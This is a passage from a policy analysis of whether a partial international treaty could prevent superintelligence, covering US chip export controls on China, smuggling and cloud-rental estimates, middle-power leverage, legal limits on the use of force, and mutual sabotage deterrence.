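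A coalition that restricted only AI products would stay closer to that kind of dispute, and its members could probably bear the cost, but an American president who expected to win the race to superintelligence could ignore the restrictions. A general embargo would be much harder to ignore, but it would seriously damage the countries that imposed it. Barrett warns that blunt restrictions to enforce a treaty that outsiders consider unfair may only start a trade war.

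## Can chip controls hold back a great power that stays outside?

The United States has restricted China's access to AI chips since October 2022, so China is the main test of what a coalition could do to a great power that refused to join a treaty. The controls have kept China short of computing power, but Chinese companies still train models only a few months behind the best American ones. Middle powers could try to restrict the United States in the same way, because it also depends on foreign factories for its chips, but they would have to expect much stronger retaliation.

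### Who could cut off whom?

No country can make leading AI chips alone. Nvidia designs most of them in California with American software, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. TSMC prints the circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. ASML buys its mirrors in Germany and its light sources in San Diego. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed it data. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of this memory, and the American company Micron makes nearly all the rest.

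| Country | What it could withhold | Who would suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Lithography machines and their maintenance | Chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, gradually, since their existing machines would keep working for a while |
| Taiwan | Finished processors | The United States, within months |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | The United States, within months |
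| Japan | Silicon wafers and the light-sensitive chemicals used to print circuits | Chipmakers everywhere, once their stocks ran out |
| United States | Chip designs, design software and parts for chipmaking machines | Everyone else in the table |
| China | Rare earths, gallium and germanium | Makers of cars, weapons and machinery |

China makes no essential part of a leading AI chip, but it refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, which go into the magnets in electric motors, missiles and factory equipment. It can therefore put pressure on the whole American economy, though not on AI in particular.

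### Four years of American controls

The October 2022 rule restricted both advanced chips and the equipment to make them, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China* explains. Nvidia responded by selling China chips just below the limits. A year later the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security lowered the limits in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and Nvidia designed a still weaker chip, the H20. In December 2024 the bureau extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment, including some that foreign companies make with American technology.

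The second Trump administration has both tightened and loosened the controls. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20 chip to China, which had already bought almost $18 billion worth. It allowed sales again in July, but Beijing then restricted imports of the chip.

In January 2026 the administration went further and offered to consider exports of the H200, a much better chip. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a company could send China at most half as many as it had shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory had to test samples, and the Chinese buyer had to screen its users. In the spring, *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* (Tom's Hardware) reported that no H200s had shipped to China. Washington required Chinese customers to use the chips only inside China,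 while Beijing had told its companies to use Nvidia hardware only abroad.

On November 16, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department extended the controls to rented chips. Data centers anywhere in the world now need an American license to provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, according to CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'* (2026). Companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil need licenses to buy advanced chips, because the department sees a high risk that the chips will end up in China. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) adds that the department acted after press reports that it had ignored smuggling. The Commerce Secretary will have wide discretion over which buyers face extra safeguards (Wang, *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*, 2026),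 so how the safeguards are applied depends heavily on who holds the office.

Under the November rule, Chinese companies can still rent chips abroad for recommendation systems, and they can rent chips in American data centers for any purpose, according to *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026). Washington could cut off a company renting chips in Virginia more easily than one renting them in Malaysia, but until it did, the company could train models in Virginia.

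The rule also exempts clusters below 12 million units of total processing performance, the US government's measure of a chip's speed, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). That is about 760 H100s. Based on Scher and colleagues' figures, a cluster of that size could reach their draft's limit on training compute in about two weeks, so a coalition enforcing a ban would need a much lower threshold.

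### China's response

China has retaliated mainly by restricting mineral exports. In December 2024, a day after the United States restricted memory chip exports, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers. In 2025 it required export licenses for several rare earths, and some car factories ran short of magnets within weeks. That October it extended the license requirement to goods that foreign companies make with small amounts of Chinese rare earths.

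Trump and Xi agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea, at the end of that month. China suspended its ban on the three metals and the broadest of its rare-earth rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for a year a rule extending its controls to affiliates of blacklisted companies.

Stan describes an unwritten bargain behind the truce, in which Washington holds off on new technology restrictions and China keeps exporting critical minerals. Neither side has fully kept to it. American officials complain that magnets arrive too slowly. *China moves against US rare earth, defence firms* (Kok, 2026) reports that in June 2026 China put export controls on ten American companies, including the rare-earth producer MP Materials, in response to a Pentagon blacklist. The chip rule in November was clearly a new technology restriction.

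Beijing promised "necessary measures" against that rule, but a week later it extended the suspension of its metals ban, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The first suspension lasted a year, while the new one runs only until January 27, 2027. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) presents the extension as goodwill and notes that a separate ban on sales to American military users remains in force. The short extension also lets Beijing threaten to reinstate the ban in two months. The wider trade truce expires sooner, on January 10, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

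### How many chips does China get?

The controls on memory and chipmaking machines have held back China's own chip industry. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Huawei's most powerful chip has about half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's 2026 output would equal about 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's. Without ASML's best machines, Huawei's manufacturer cannot print circuits as densely as TSMC, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

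Memory is the tighter limit for now. Around a third of Huawei's chips this year depend on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled in, and Epoch AI assumes the stockpile will run out by December. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI estimated the supply from each source of memory separately. The total agrees with a press report of Huawei's plans, but the share from each source is uncertain.

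The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* is more pessimistic about Huawei, saying that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave it with less than half of Nvidia's output. By Epoch AI's figures, a hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be almost four times Nvidia's, so the Council must have started from a much lower estimate of Huawei's output or expected extraordinary growth at Nvidia. Both agree that Huawei is very far behind.

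Smuggling has added a lot to China's supply, but nobody knows how much. Scher and colleagues put the total at 100,000 to 1 million H100s and give no source. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) has the most detailed estimate. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made an earlier one, CNAS (2025), and the newsletter ChinaTalk made another in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

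| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 | Chinese sellers and press reports |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million | The CNAS estimate, projected forward |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million | Indictments, press reports and Chinese sellers |

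The three estimates overlap, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method. CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

Epoch AI also added up the chips in known cases, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nine-tenths of them come from two cases: an American indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro, and a press investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose missing chips may not have gone to China. To estimate the total, Epoch AI had to guess what share of smuggling is discovered. Its median guess is 25%, partly because the authorities detect about that share of tax evasion, but it allows anything from 10% to 80%. At 10%, the known cases would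 imply eight times as much smuggling as at 80%.

Trade records provide separate evidence on chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

Chinese companies can rent computing power through the cloud instead of smuggling chips. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that American companies sold about 20 million H100-equivalents from 2022 through 2025, of which around 9 million are available to rent. Chinese customers use only part of these, but even a tenth would exceed Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that Stan cites, forecast that nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from this kind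 of access. If so, the November rule could matter more than any crackdown on smugglers.

### Why is the gap in models so small?

Chinese companies have not fallen years behind, even with so few chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that export controls affect a whole industry more easily than a single training run. A company that is short of chips can still gather enough for one important model, but then has fewer left for experiments and customers. A country in that position earns less from AI and tries fewer ideas, but it can stay near the frontier. Slowing a country this way would not be enough for a superintelligence ban, because a single training run could defeat the ban.

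China's shortage has causes besides the controls. In testimony to a House committee, Chan also blamed limited capital. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Beijing's own restrictions on the H20 and H200 chips have made the shortage worse.

Chinese companies also save computing power through distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The developer then doesn't have to repeat all of the work that went into the stronger model. It needs an account with the American company that offers that model, or someone willing to resell access, but it doesn't need the company's chips.

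In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) quotes an American official as saying that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. These are opinions rather than measurements, and both sides have motives for them, since American officials would like to blame copying and Chinese developers would like credit for their own research.

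Distillation would help Chinese companies much less if American companies kept their best models private, but access is hard to restrict for only some users. Washington's order to Anthropic in June 2026 covered only foreign nationals, but the company had to suspend its two best models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time.

Anthropic argues that China could catch up if Washington leaves such loopholes open. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and would gain if the loopholes were closed, but the small gap between American and Chinese models does suggest that chip controls are not enough.

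### Could middle powers do this to the United States?

American AI companies would quickly feel a cut in chip supplies. CNAS (2026) expects chip production to be the constraint on their expansion for at least the next year, so they have no surplus.

Forethought proposes that democratic middle powers help the United States in return for access to its AI. The plan depends on their being able to threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China if Washington refuses. Later they could demand kill switches that would let them disable the chips in American data centers if Washington broke its promises. They could also demand a pause in AI development, though Forethought expects that the United States might refuse, because a government that saw little danger in continuing would have a lot to lose by pausing. Forethought thinks the middle powers should start using their leverage early, because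 it will shrink as the United States pulls further ahead.

Threatening to sell chips to China makes sense for a government that wants access to AI, but not for one that wants a ban, because carrying out the threat would speed up China's AI development to punish the other leading power. A coalition against superintelligence would have to withhold chips from both powers, so its members would lose their two largest potential customers and have no great power to protect them.

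The United States could also retaliate through the same supply chain. ASML cannot build its best machines without American light sources, and TSMC would have far fewer advanced chips to make without American designs. Members would also lose supplies for their own AI projects, such as Noetra, a Japanese effort to build AI for robots and factories that plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) predicts that Washington would respond with license conditions, tariffs or pressure through security relationships even to a much milder middle-power project. It advises middle powers not to use their place in the supply chain as a weapon, because this would invite a confrontation.

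Many likely coalition members have also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure the supply of minerals, chips and AI. Its 24 signatories include Japan, South Korea and the European Union. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter that would forbid the group's members to belong to "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. The draft seems aimed at China's AI organization, and it is unclear whether the department sent it. But its wording could also cover a coalition that withheld chips from the United States.

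Even a perfect embargo would leave the United States with the chips it already had. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the American stock would otherwise grow at the same rate, a complete cutoff would leave the country with 40% of the computing power it would have had after one year, and 16% after two.

Better algorithms would make up for part of this. Each year, reaching a given level of ability takes about a third as much compute as the year before. Without an embargo, the effective computing power available for training would therefore grow about 7.5-fold a year (2.5 × 3). Under an embargo, it would still grow about threefold, and American companies would need, by a rough estimate, 22 months to make a normal year's progress. Progress might slow more than this because researchers need chips to find better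 algorithms, but TSMC's factory in Arizona and Micron's memory plants would reduce the embargo's effect.

A delay of that size could be valuable if others used the time well. But if American companies were two years from superintelligence when the embargo began, they would still reach it in under four years.

### Trading chips for limits

The controls have given Washington leverage, but so far it has used them to bargain over trade. At Busan it suspended a restriction in return for minerals, not for any limit on AI development.

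The H200 rule of January 2026 contains some of what a deal trading chips for limits on training would need. Chinese buyers could have bought good chips if they screened their users and told the United States which foreign customers had remote access. A treaty could replace that screening with inspections and allow only training below an agreed limit. China would have gained a great deal, since three million H200s would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

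Yet Beijing discouraged its companies from using the H200 at home, probably to protect Huawei's market and to avoid relying on a supplier that Washington could cut off again. An offer of chips might therefore need guarantees that a later American president could not easily withdraw. Middle powers would have trouble giving such guarantees because the chips they could offer China are mostly American designs.

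## Could a partial treaty prevent superintelligence?

A partial treaty is one in force while at least one state able to develop frontier AI is a nonmember. Such a treaty could delay superintelligence but probably couldn't prevent it for the decades that Scher and colleagues want. The length of the delay depends mostly on which states stay outside, and the table gives rough estimates for four possible sets of members. The frontier here means the level of the best models on the day members stop, so a nonmember that reached it would still have to get from there to superintelligence.

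| Inside | Outside | Time until a nonmember reaches the frontier | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | Some other states | One to three years, or longer if both powers enforce the halt | The two powers stop trusting each other |
| United States | China | Six to 12 months | The United States leaves as China catches up |
| China | United States | None | American companies carry on |
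| Neither | Both | None | Pressure comes too late or is too weak |

### Both leading powers inside

Scher and colleagues expect that if the United States and China halted development, the next closest developer would catch up in a couple of years. Other countries are still behind. Downing (2026, *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*) reports that in October the French company Mistral had the best model from outside the United States and China, but that it scored below open models from four Chinese companies. Mistral is pitching the model to businesses that worry about losing access to closed AI, according to Nolan (2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). If France stayed outside the treaty, Mistral could offer those customers steady improvements that its halted competitors could not.

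A nonmember might need less than two years, because it could start from someone else's model. Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about three months behind the public frontier, and the copies couldn't be recalled under any treaty.

A single large training run does not need a superpower's computing power either. Epoch AI estimates that training an earlier Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Kimi scored within two points of OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out less than six months before it and may have taken 11 times as much compute. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, about 700 H100s could repeat Kimi's training in three months. Noetra, the Japanese robotics project, plans to use almost 40 times as many Nvidia processors.

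But that figure covers only the final run. A developer also needs chips for experiments and people who know which experiments to try. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier development. A halt would put many of them out of work, and MIRI worries that even a few who moved to a nonmember country could help that country disproportionately. Members would therefore forbid their citizens to assist banned research anywhere and pay former AI developers to do safer work. In the 1990s, the International Science and Technology Center similarly kept Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs.

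The two powers could also keep the nonmember from getting more chips. MIRI thinks a country with little computing power would need many years of research to compensate with better algorithms. One to three years is therefore a reasonable estimate of how long a weakly enforced halt would last, and strong enforcement could make it last much longer.

The halt could easily fail sooner because the pause may stop being worthwhile for the two powers. In Gan's main example, this happens after about 19 months, even with no third country involved. A nonmember would make the pause harder to sustain because either power could secretly move its banned research there. MIRI also expects that if a nonmember raced to build superintelligence, members that had their own chips and doubted they could stop that country might abandon the treaty and race too.

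### Only the United States inside

Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Several later comparisons help test this estimate. Most of them cover models with downloadable weights, the best of which are Chinese. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete, and *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, eight of them private.

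| Source | What it compares | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Overall score, December 2026 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | Overall score, average since January 2026 | 4 |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | 6–7 |
| Epoch AI | All Chinese models, average since 2023 | 7 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 |

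Six months is near the middle of these estimates. The private benchmarks deserve extra weight because developers can't train on questions they haven't seen. The shortest gaps may therefore understate how far behind the followers are.

These figures measure how far behind China is, though, not how long it would take to catch up with a leader that had halted. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch up.

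China would then have to go on to superintelligence by itself. Suppose China takes g months to reach the frontier, American companies would have needed L months to get from there to superintelligence, and China advances at a fraction v of the American speed. The pause then delays superintelligence by

D = g + L(1/v − 1).

With g at six months and L at 24, the delay is six months if China moves as fast as the United States would have, and 12 months if it moves at 80% of that speed. Gan assumes that ten times the computing power makes research about three times faster. On that assumption, a country with a seventh of the American computing power would move at about 40% of the American speed, and the delay would be 42 months. Nobody knows L or v, and the delay would shrink if American researchers moved to China. Still, six months looks closer to the minimum delay than to the most likely one.

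The United States and its allies could lengthen the delay by tightening chip controls, although Chinese companies have so far stayed close to the frontier despite the existing controls.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, a Chinese government in the lead might be willing to slow down. But Chinese companies would reach the old frontier just by continuing their present work, and American politicians would see their country's lead shrink every month.

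The United States would therefore probably want to leave the treaty before China caught up, but the MIRI draft's 12-month notice period would not allow that. If China were going to catch up six months into the pause, Washington would have to give notice six months before the pause began to resume development by then. Even with the four months' notice that Finke recommends, it would have to decide two months into the pause.

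### Only China inside

If only China joined, the frontier would keep advancing because American companies set it. The American lead would grow, and other countries would lose their best source of new downloadable models. According to Raschka, the strongest American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, is about six months behind the frontier, compared with about three months for China's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

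A Chinese halt could still affect American politics. Washington's main argument against slowing down is that China would win, and a verified halt would make that argument hard to maintain. American companies might then face stricter rules at home, or they might treat the halt as a chance to secure a permanent advantage. China could not know in advance which would happen.

China could withhold rare earths and other treaty members might withhold chips, but the United States could keep training models on the chips it already had. If the United States continued to pull ahead, China would probably leave the treaty and resume its own program.

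### Neither inside

A treaty without either leading power would have no direct effect on frontier AI development. Its members could only try to slow the two powers down or persuade them to join, and their success would depend on timing, according to the middle-power treaty proposal. If the coalition formed early, trade and diplomacy might be enough. Once a leading power believed superintelligence was near, it might accept enormous temporary losses for a chance at total victory, and even complete economic isolation could fail to stop it.

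Governments may be close to believing that whoever wins the AI race will take everything. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They also note that in 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop AI as capable as humans. A government that really held that belief would not be deterred by a recession.

When a critic made this point, one of the drafters replied that it would be surprising if the coalition formed so fast that it never had to use its penalties. The drafter hoped harsh economic measures would at least slow the leading powers' programs and give middle powers time to develop a military deterrent.

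### When trade pressure fails

Both drafts allow members to use force against a country that is building superintelligence. Article XII of the MIRI draft calls this a "protective action." A member would need credible evidence that someone, inside or outside the treaty, was trying to build superintelligence or was about to. Except in an emergency, it would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It could then sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centers.

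The attack would have to be necessary and proportionate. The attacker would publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop, and it could not use the attack to change a government or annex territory. Other members would promise not to retaliate or treat the attack as aggression.

The Executive Council would review each action afterward, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself. An earlier text, published as *Article XII*, at least had the Council report its reviews to a conference of all members.

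The middle-power draft is less detailed. Countries that joined would agree that the most dangerous AI research is an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, and that they may defend themselves against it.

That would be hard to reconcile with existing law. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other except in self-defense or with Security Council authorization. Article 51, which Scher and colleagues cite, recognizes the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs." Many governments also accept that a state may strike first against an imminent attack. The classic test comes from the *Caroline* affair of 1837, in which British forces destroyed a ship in American territory. US Secretary of State Daniel Webster wrote that the need for self-defense must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation." The response must also be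 proportionate.

A data center training a large model would not normally meet this standard. Its owners would not be planning an attack, and the danger might be months away or never arrive. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor that it believed would help Iraq make weapons, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike. Some governments and lawyers now argue that a threat is imminent if a state has one last chance to stop it. This reading would help the drafters, but the last chance to stop a superintelligence might come before anyone could show that the project was dangerous.

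Members can't solve the problem by declaring among themselves that such research counts as an attack. A treaty doesn't bind nonmembers, and the UN Charter overrides other treaties that conflict with it. Security Council approval would make an attack lawful, but any of five countries can veto it. If both leading powers joined the treaty, they might get approval to act against a small holdout, but either of them would veto an attack on itself.

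The larger danger is nuclear war. Scher and colleagues list several precedents, including the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's enrichment centrifuges, the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, but in three of the four memberships the most important nonmember would be the United States or China, which do. Either government might see the bombing of its most valuable data centers as the start of a wider war.

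Scher and colleagues reply that force should be a last resort, aimed at narrow targets, and should end once the threat does. They add that no agreement can stop a government from doing what it thinks its security requires, so clear rules could deter reckless projects and limit abuse. That is a good reason for the United States and China to agree on rules for each other. Such rules would do less to reduce the danger if one of them stayed outside the treaty, because it would not have promised to refrain from retaliating.

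MIRI argues that a misaligned superintelligence would be worse than nuclear war. Even if that is true, a government considering an attack would have to weigh the risk of immediate war against a project that might fail or turn out to be controllable. Few middle powers would attack, and a leading power that knew this would have little reason to fear their threat to do so.

### Could sabotage work without a treaty?

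Leading powers might deter each other from building superintelligence without joining a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If China saw an American project getting close to superintelligence, it could secretly corrupt the training run, then openly attack the data center's computers, and finally bomb the data center. The United States could do the same to China. If each expected the other to stop its project, neither would gain by trying to build superintelligence.

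Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang deny advocating attacks. They compare their work to Cold War writing on mutual assured destruction, which analyzed a standoff still forming between the nuclear powers. They think a similar standoff over AI may soon exist, and that governments could make it more stable.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a MIRI research agenda, explains what deterrence through sabotage would require. Each side would need to say clearly which activities would trigger sabotage, be able to detect them, and have the means and the will to respond. Security at AI projects would also have to be strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists, but weak enough for a rival government to watch the work and disrupt it.

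That balance might not last, because companies want better security to protect their models from theft. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects became very resistant to sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. They see one advantage of mutual deterrence over racing, which is that it would slow both sides down.

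Deterrence also depends on each side judging the other's progress correctly. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are often unreliable. One government could think a project was harmless while its rival thought it was about to become decisive. A secret cyberattack could make this worse, since a country might enter a crisis without knowing that its rival had compromised its systems.

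MAIM would therefore work better alongside a treaty that both powers had joined. Inspectors could tell each power what was happening in the other's data centers, and the treaty's limits on training would be a clearer threshold than "close to superintelligence." MAIM would add little to a treaty that neither leading power had joined, because most middle powers could not make a comparable threat.

### What else could a partial treaty achieve?

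A partial treaty might be worth having even if it could not prevent superintelligence by itself. If it caused a delay of a year or two, researchers could use the time to work on alignment, and governments could use it to negotiate. Having a treaty that some countries had already put into practice would also save time if a serious accident suddenly made the leading powers willing to join. They would probably rewrite the parts about who makes decisions, but could keep many of the technical rules.

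Experienced inspectors might be even more useful. Scher and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which uses more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals to monitor nuclear sites. Nobody could build an equivalent for AI in a few weeks. Middle powers could start by inspecting their own data centers, many of which use the same Nvidia chips as American ones, to learn how well different methods detect forbidden training. Their inspectors would still have little experience with the largest facilities, but the leading powers could begin with tested equipment.

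Members could do most of this without sanctions or threats of force. A small group of countries could write the rules and train inspectors now, then add trade restrictions once enough others had joined. Delaying the restrictions would put less pressure on holdouts at first, but also give them less reason to retaliate.

The main argument against a partial treaty is that it could let a less careful nonmember take the lead. MIRI accepts that if only some countries join, the most responsible developers slow down while the reckless ones race ahead. This matters most when one leading power joins without the other. Suppose superintelligence would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if American companies built it first, and a 30% chance if Chinese companies did. An American halt that let China go first would reduce the danger only if the extra time cut the Chinese risk by more than a third,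 to below 20%. That could happen if American researchers spent the pause on alignment and gave China their results, but the American government could not be sure that China would use them.

Someone who thinks the two countries would be equally careful, or that neither could control superintelligence, should worry much less about who builds it first. Any delay would then reduce the risk if researchers used it well. They might still reject a one-sided halt because they care which government would rule the world if alignment succeeded.

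A coalition that included neither the United States nor China would have almost no lead to give up. It could still change the balance between those two countries, because a chip embargo would hurt the United States more than China, which already makes some of its own chips. But Huawei makes so few chips that China would need years to build up as much computing power as the United States already has.
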